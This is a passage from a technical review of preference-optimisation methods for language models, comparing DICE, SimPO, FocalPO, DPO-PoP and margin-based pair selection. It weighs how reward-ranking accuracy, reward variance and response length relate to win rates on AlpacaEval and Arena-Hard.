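The explicit reward model's labels added 3.8 points to the win rate after the first DPO run, and the implicit reward's labels added 1.0. A win rate near 11% on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1 point, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger gains from self-labelling. Its method, DICE, starts from a DPO-trained model and samples 16 responses per prompt. Two rounds raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr-7B and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama-3-8B model. Reusing the original preference pairs instead raised the Llama model's win rate only to 21.0%, and Zephyr's fell to 5.0% in the second round.

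DICE makes two changes to the basic recipe. The first corrects a bias towards length. Under the uncorrected implicit reward, preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than dispreferred ones, so Chen, Liu and colleagues subtract a penalty for each character, set to bring the average difference close to zero. Second, they mix in some of the original preference pairs so that the model doesn't learn only from its own judgements. The table shows how these changes affected Zephyr's win rate in the first round.

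| Length penalty | Share of original pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.3% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 0 | 18.9% | 2,109 |
| None | 50% | 15.9% | 2,600 |
| 0.023 | 50% | 19.0% | 1,848 |
| 0.046 | 50% | 14.9% | 1,185 |

Without either change, self-labelling added only 0.6 points, close to the 1.0-point gain in Lin and colleagues' experiment, which also used uncorrected implicit rewards. Most of the first-round gain came from the length penalty. Length bias may therefore partly explain why the implicit reward did poorly as a labeller in Lin and colleagues' study. They didn't correct the explicit model's scores either, so a fair test would apply the same correction to both.

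Chen, Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of labels on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, with GPT-4o's judgements as the standard. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs. An explicit reward model with the same base and preference data agreed on 62.4%, and another trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%. They conclude that the implicit reward has an advantage in ranking its own model's responses.

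The choice of pairs probably favoured the implicit reward, though. The pairs came from DICE's data set, so each contained the responses that the length-corrected implicit reward had scored highest and lowest out of 16. Its scores for the two were bound to differ clearly, while the explicit models' scores might have hardly differed. Random pairs of Zephyr's responses would have been a fairer test.

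The selection test by Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem because every scorer judged the same candidates. The explicit model was more accurate for every number of candidates. Using its probabilities as soft labels for DPO also gave a higher win rate than using those of an implicit reward.

Chen, Liu and colleagues saw no continued improvement from self-labelling beyond three rounds, and they warn that a poorly trained implicit reward can make the process collapse.

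### Accurate reward models as teachers

An explicit reward model can also train a policy by reinforcement learning, but the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues showed that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a good result. Iterative DPO uses only the order of the reward model's scores, while policy-gradient methods such as PPO also use their sizes. These methods raise or lower a response's probability according to how far its reward is above or below the policy's average.

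Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed the effect of reward variance, which measures how widely the rewards of the policy's own responses are spread:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

If the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero and the policy hardly changes, even when the reward model ranks them perfectly. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long.

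Suppose a policy writes a good, a fair and a poor response equally often, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and so ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, so it ranks the poor response above the fair one and has an accuracy of 67%. If the policy has one adjustable score per response, training it on the less accurate reward model initially raises the true reward 25 times as fast.

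Multiplying the first model's rewards by 50 would remove the problem in this example. The problem is harder to fix if the reward model separates other responses widely but barely distinguishes those the policy writes. Rescaling over a broad set of responses then leaves the reward differences between the policy's own responses small.

To test the theory, Razin, Wang and colleagues treated ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true reward. They trained other reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs sampled from the starting policy, Pythia-2.8B. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. All rewards were on a comparable scale.

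| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on equal shares of both | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

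The compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones did. For about the first two epochs, training on some of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the artificial one, and Razin, Wang and colleagues note that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with the gain. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

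Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward stops rising sooner and may fall as the policy exploits the model's errors. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ selection, which uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

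The best reward model also depends on the policy. When Razin, Wang and colleagues used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama policies, no single reward model was best for every policy. Training with the highest-variance reward model increased that model's own score the most in every case, but the model was inaccurate and didn't produce the largest gain in true reward.

A benchmark that closely matches the intended use may predict results better. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs in which both responses are of high general quality but only one meets a particular user's stated needs. They report that accuracy on these pairs correlates better with results after best-of-$n$ selection and PPO than accuracy on earlier personal-preference benchmarks does. The correlation could still be modest, even if it is better than for earlier benchmarks.

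Some ranking errors can speed up learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) considered a policy that often produces a mediocre response and rarely the best one. For example, the best response might have a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, the mediocre one a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all others a reward of −1. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per response, the mediocre response's score would initially grow about 26 times as fast as the best one's, because the policy produces it much more often. Training can then stall with nearly all the probability on the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, the policy moves directly towards the best one.

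Shang and colleagues also identify errors that do little harm. One is misjudging a response the policy almost never writes. Another is misranking a response whose reward is still below the policy's average, since training usually lowers its probability anyway. They adjusted ranking accuracy to exclude the second kind of error, then used 13 reward models to train each of four language models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

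## Training methods that change which pairs are ranked correctly

To test whether accurate ranking makes a model write better, researchers can change the loss or the training pairs so that the model ranks different pairs correctly, then check whether its responses improve. This is a more direct test than comparing checkpoints or reward models, which can't show causation. However, such changes rarely affect accuracy alone and can also alter response length, the number of updates and how far the model moves from its starting point.

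### Rewarding likelihood per token

SimPO changes the reward itself. Its loss on one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\mu\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the target margin. A pair that this reward ranks correctly also has the correct order by average log-likelihood per token, which DPO doesn't guarantee. When Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO on UltraFeedback in 2024, almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had the opposite order by average log-likelihood.

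They also found that SimPO ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO, and they attribute SimPO's better responses to this. But they scored each model with its own reward, so the two accuracies measure different things. When Im and colleagues scored both methods with the same reward, SimPO was slightly more accurate than DPO on Llama but much less accurate on OLMo.

SimPO's win rates were higher in every setting Meng and colleagues tried. In the table, "base" means they first fine-tuned a pretrained model on public chat data. "Instruct" means they started from a released chat model and built the pairs from its own responses.

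| Setting | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 15.9% | 23.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct, better labels | 48.2% | 53.7% | 35.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct, better labels | 67.8% | 72.4% | 58.9% | 59.1% |

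The better labels came from ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than the PairRM used for the other instruct runs. Changing the labeller raised DPO's win rate on Llama by 7.9 points, more than switching from DPO to SimPO did with either set of labels. With the better labels, the two methods had the same raw win rate, 47.5%. SimPO led by 5.5 points only after the correction for length, because its responses were about 11% shorter.

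Meng and colleagues also removed SimPO's two main components one at a time and added each to DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2% | 23.0% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
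| SimPO without a target margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |

In the base setting, length normalisation brought DPO within half a point of SimPO. Length-normalised DPO still uses a reference model, so its reward and likelihood can still be mismatched. That mismatch therefore can't be the main reason standard DPO scored lower there. Length is a better explanation, since preferred responses in the base data tend to be longer. In the instruct setting, where preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths, length normalisation lowered DPO's score by 5 points.

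Removing length normalisation from SimPO harmed both its ranking accuracy and the text the model wrote. When the preferred response was shorter, the model on average gave the dispreferred one a higher reward, and it wrote long, repetitive text. A systematic ranking error like this can evidently carry over into what a model writes.

The target margin provides a cleaner test, because Meng and colleagues varied only $\mu$ and kept the rest of the loss fixed. Held-out accuracy kept rising as $\mu$ increased, but the win rate rose and then fell. In the worked pair from earlier, the average log-probabilities are −1.97 and −2.60, and SimPO's reward with $\beta = 2$ ranks the pair correctly by 1.27. The pair's weight in the gradient is 0.22 without a target and 0.58 with $\mu = 1.6$. With a large target, training therefore keeps widening the margin on pairs that are already ranked correctly. Large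 targets also lowered the average likelihood of preferred responses, so the fall in win rate may reflect how far the model had moved.

More extensive tuning is another possible cause of SimPO's lead. Apart from the learning rate, Meng and colleagues' search ranges allowed 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\mu$ for SimPO but only three values of $\beta$ for DPO. However, they tuned every baseline and found that many other DPO variants had no consistent advantage over DPO, so poor baseline tuning is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

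A model's win rate can also rise while its performance on other tasks falls. The Llama model trained with SimPO on the better labels fell from 78.5% to 57.4% on a test of school mathematics. A lower learning rate kept the mathematics score at 77.9% but reduced the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 38.8%. Gemma did not show this trade-off.

### Giving misranked pairs less weight

DPO gives its largest weights to the pairs that its implicit reward misranks, but Chen and colleagues found that it corrects few of the reference model's wrong rankings. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *FocalPO* that emphasising misranked pairs is largely ineffective and that training should concentrate on pairs the model can already rank correctly.

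They adapted focal loss, a method from computer vision that makes a classifier concentrate on hard examples, and reversed its purpose. Let $m$ be the reward margin and $p = \sigma(m)$ the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the correct preference. DPO's loss is $-\log p$, and FocalPO multiplies it by a power of $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FocalPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[p^{\kappa}\log p\big]$$

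The factor $p^\kappa$ is close to 1 for a pair in the right order and shrinks towards zero as the ranking gets worse. Differentiating with respect to $m$ gives the weight of a pair in the gradient:

$$w(m) = (1-p)\,p^{\kappa}\,(1+\kappa\log p)$$

The first factor is DPO's own weight. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting curve as bell-shaped, peaking at margins near zero. They used $\kappa = 0.05$ throughout, for which the formula gives the following weights.

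| Reward margin | DPO weight | FocalPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

FocalPO's weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2, which is near zero only in comparison with very large margins. A pair misranked by 2 still gets six times the weight of a pair ranked correctly by 2. FocalPO therefore mainly limits the influence of badly misranked pairs, and it differs little from DPO for pairs with small margins. Below a margin of −20, the weight becomes negative and training makes the misranking worse, but margins that extreme should be rare.

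FocalPO's weights depend on the implicit reward, but the finding that motivated it, from Chen and colleagues, is about which response has the higher likelihood. Liu and colleagues write that the implicit reward model makes these wrong rankings before training, but every implicit reward is zero at that point, so every pair has the same weight. FocalPO would treat the worked pair as correctly ranked, even though its likelihood order is still wrong. The scaled reference term that Chen and colleagues tested is closer to the idea behind FocalPO, because it can shift weight away from the reference model's mistakes.

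Liu and colleagues trained two models, with these results:

| Method | Llama-3-Instruct 8B: length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B base: length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 33.1% | 20.6% | 18.6% | 16.4% |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 33.8% | 21.5% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| FocalPO | 54.7% | 49.8% | 34.6% | 22.5% | 20.1% | 17.1% |

FocalPO's 6.5-point lead over DPO on Llama is substantial, but its 1-point lead over SimPO is smaller than the standard error of a single AlpacaEval score, which is about 1.4 points at this level.

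The baselines may also be unreliable. The AlpacaEval scores for DPO and SimPO on Llama are identical to those Meng and colleagues reported, so Liu and colleagues probably reused them, and differences in set-up could then account for part of the gain. The Arena-Hard scores do not match. Meng and colleagues reported 35.2% for DPO and 36.5% for SimPO with the same pairs, both above FocalPO's 34.6%. On Mistral, DPO scored 20.6% in Liu and colleagues' paper and 15.1% in Meng and colleagues' runs, a difference as large as most of the gains claimed for new losses.

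Liu and colleagues tested FocalPO against a loss that emphasises misranked pairs instead. FocalPO did better than DPO, and the opposing loss did worse. However, the opposing loss, $-(1-p)\log p$, was also a much stronger change to DPO, with an exponent of 1 rather than FocalPO's 0.05. For a pair ranked correctly with a reward margin of 2, it cuts the weight to about a quarter of DPO's, whereas FocalPO changes that weight by about 1%. The opposing loss may have done worse because the change was too strong, not because it emphasised the wrong pairs.

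FocalPO's main results are win rates, so they don't show whether its rankings became more or less accurate. They suggest that DPO can give less weight to the pairs it ranks worst without lowering win rates, but they don't show that better rankings improved the responses.

### Weak and strong preferences

The clearest separation between ranking and writing comes from a method that uses the strength of each preference. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, proposed asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator might say, for example, that A beats B by more than C beats D. Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the weaker preference's reward margin as a target for the stronger one:

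$$-\log\sigma\big(m_{\text{strong}} - \text{clip}(m_{\text{weak}})\big)$$

Clipping keeps the target between 0 and 10. A slowly updated copy of the model computes the target, and only the stronger pair affects the gradient.

The comparisons come from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs and are constructed in two ways. The strength of a pair's preference is the difference between its two responses' scores. Iterative sampling compares every pair with two weaker ones, so every pair receives two updates. Random sampling draws two pairs at random and trains on the stronger. With the same total number of updates, random sampling would give a pair at the 90th percentile of strength 3.6 updates on average and a pair at the 10th percentile 0.4.

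The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over six runs. Accuracy is implicit-reward accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Win rates are against DPO, with UltraRM, a larger reward model, as the judge. Of the three margin baselines, one requires a margin of 1 for every pair, another uses the score difference as the margin, and the last multiplies the loss by that difference.

| Method | Accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
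|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Loss scaled by score difference | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Iterative sampling had a held-out accuracy about 8 points higher than the nearest baseline, so someone choosing a model by that measure would have picked it. But random sampling produced the best responses, even though it was no more accurate than DPO.

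The same split appeared with Llama-3.1-8B, although Chittepu and colleagues give no error bars for it.

| Method | Accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 71.6% | – | 10.4% |
| Score difference as margin | 70% | 73.7% | 59% | 11.2% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 82% | 75.4% | 56% | 12.9% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71% | 76.3% | 63% | 14.6% |

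The iterative model had a higher win rate than DPO at both sizes, so higher accuracy didn't make it worse than DPO. However, the extra 9 to 11 points of accuracy over random sampling didn't lead to better responses.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute the split to differences in which pairs each model ranks correctly. The iterative model did better on weak preferences but worse on strong ones. Accuracy counts every pair equally, so small improvements on many weak preferences can outweigh errors on a few strong ones. The pairwise formula for win rate in the theory section also accounts for how much better one response is than the other.

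Suppose that 70% of the pairs are weak preferences, with a quality gap of 0.1, and 30% are strong ones, with a gap of 0.6. One model ranks 60% of the weak pairs and 95% of the strong pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 70.5%. Another ranks 80% of both kinds correctly. If each correctly ranked pair adds its quality gap to a model's score and each wrongly ranked pair subtracts it, the first model averages 0.176 per pair and the second 0.150. The less accurate model would then have the higher win rate if training changed the probability ratios by similar amounts in every pair.

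Weak preferences are also more likely to have wrong labels. UltraFeedback's scores come from language models, and a small difference between two scores may be noise. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the iterative model overfitted to these pairs. They derived a bound on ranking error that contains the term $\sqrt{\sum_i 1/m_i^2}$, where $m_i$ is the margin required of pair $i$. A pair with a required margin of 0.1 adds as much to that sum as 100 pairs with a margin of 1. The bound assumes a linear reward and fixed margins, neither of which applies to DPO-PoP, so they use it only for intuition.

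RewardBench scores correlated more strongly with length-controlled win rate than UltraFeedback accuracy did. Across the six methods tested at each size, the rank correlation for RewardBench was about 0.64 at 3 billion parameters and 0.83 at 8 billion, compared with −0.35 and 0.62 for UltraFeedback. Six methods are too few for firm conclusions, but the results suggest that accuracy on pairs unlike the training data may be more informative than accuracy on similar pairs.

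Other experiments in the same study changed accuracy without a matching change in writing:

- When Chittepu and colleagues replaced the strength labels with random ones, the iterative model's accuracy rose slightly and its win rate fell.
- When they made labelling errors more common between preferences of similar strength, the iterative model's accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.3%, while its win rate against DPO stayed between 54% and 56%.
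- A second epoch lowered the accuracy of all three margin baselines by about 2 points, but two of them gained in win rate.
- With GPT-4.1 as the annotator and only 5,000 pairs, the loss scaled by score difference had the highest accuracy, 64.0%, but a win rate of just 50.7% against DPO. Random DPO-PoP had an accuracy of 63.0% and a win rate of 62.2%.

Random labels may have raised accuracy because they shift the training towards weak pairs as well as removing information. If the weaker partners are drawn uniformly, reversing half of the labels sends more updates to weak preferences, about 3.3 at the 10th percentile of strength and 1.1 at the 90th.

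The source of the 8-point gain is not fully clear. Two epochs of ordinary DPO also give every pair two updates, but they lowered accuracy to 68.4%. Spreading updates evenly is therefore not enough to explain the gain. Either the adaptive targets or some detail of how the comparisons were constructed must also contribute.

The comparison controls for training time reasonably well, because two epochs of baseline training involve nearly the same number of updates as DPO-PoP. None of the two-epoch baselines reached random DPO-PoP's 62.4%. The choice of judge is weaker, because UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of comparisons. Random DPO-PoP also ranked first under an independent reward model, with a win rate of 64.3%, compared with 59.3% for the iterative version.

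### Selecting pairs by their margin

Developers can also train on fewer pairs without changing the loss. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward margin. They computed the margins with an existing DPO-trained Llama 3 model and its reference model, then trained a different model, the supervised version of Tulu 3 8B, on the selected pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Skywork and RLHFlow are datasets of synthetically labelled pairs.

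| Data set | Smallest-margin 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Training on the selected pairs scored 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than training on a random sample on every data set. Each difference is about the size of the sampling error, though the consistency is encouraging. Much of the apparent efficiency has little to do with margins, since training on a random 10% of the pairs worked nearly as well as training on all of them, or better.

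Qi and colleagues select the 10% of pairs with the smallest signed margins, so the pairs that the selecting model misranks most badly come first. They describe small-margin pairs as boundary cases about which the model is uncertain, but many of the selected pairs are probably ones it confidently misranks. If the model ranks 90% or fewer of the pairs correctly, it misranks every selected pair, and DPO-trained models often score well below 90% on preference data.

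This need not contradict FocalPO, which reduces the weight of badly misranked pairs, because the two methods measure the margin with different models. FocalPO uses the model being trained and updates the weights as it learns. Qi and colleagues use another model's margins once, before training begins, and the selected pairs then start with the same weight as any others. A pair that the selecting model misranks may be easy for the model being trained to rank correctly.

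Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, provide evidence on what separates useful hard pairs from harmful ones. They scored each pair by

$$\big|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big| - \big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big|$$

where $r$ is the reward from an explicit reward model. A high score means that the explicit reward model sees a clear difference between the responses but the language model does not. Before training, DPO's implicit reward is zero for every response, so they used SimPO's reward for $\hat r_\theta$ instead. Their "implicit margin" is therefore a difference in average log-likelihood under the starting model.

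Training Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with SimPO on the top 40% of pairs by this score gave length-controlled win rates 2.5 and 6.2 points higher, and Arena-Hard scores 4.7 and 7.1 points higher, than training on a random 40%. Selecting by the combined score also worked better than selecting for a large explicit margin or a small implicit margin alone.

Taking absolute values excludes pairs on which the two models confidently disagree. In one example, the explicit reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher, while the language model scored the right one 5.5 higher. A signed score would be 11.7, nearly seven times the signed average, and would put this mislabelled pair near the top. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, below that version's average of about 1.3. GPT-4's judgements also matched the labels more often for pairs selected by the absolute version.

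A preference label is more likely to be wrong when a reasonably accurate scorer disagrees with it. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and a scorer identifies the better response 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the labelling errors. Then 31% of the labels it disagrees with are wrong, compared with 3% of those it agrees with. Among its most confident judgements, where it might be right 95% of the time, 68% of the disagreements would be labelling errors. If all labels were correct, every disagreement would be the scorer's error. Huang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting with known preference probabilities, always training on the pair furthest from its ideal margin takes less than half as many steps as sampling pairs uniformly.

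FocalPO and small-margin selection are therefore compatible if "small" means close to zero. The model has little left to learn from pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, and badly misranked pairs are often mislabelled. The signed selection is harder to reconcile with this, since it should select many mislabelled pairs. When Qi and colleagues trained an explicit reward model on SHP pairs, cutting the selection from the lowest 10% to the lowest 5% reduced its RewardBench accuracy from 70.6% to 62.8%. This may be a sign of mislabelling, but the smaller set also had half as many pairs, which might explain the drop instead.

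A small implicit margin means that the model hardly distinguishes the two responses, whereas a weak preference means that the labeller saw little difference between them. Huang and colleagues' score is higher for strong preferences that the model has not yet learned, which is consistent with the success of random sampling in DPO-PoP.

These selection experiments provide less evidence about ranking accuracy than about data, because Qi and colleagues measured accuracy for explicit reward models trained on the selected pairs, but not for the policies. On Skywork, the reward model trained on the selected 10% was less accurate than the one trained on the full set (75.9% against 78.1%), even though the policy trained on the selected pairs had the higher win rate. The reward model and the policy started from different base models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Response length may also have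 contributed, because the selected Skywork responses were about 7% longer than average, and choosing the longest pairs produced 28% of the reward model's improvement over a random sample.
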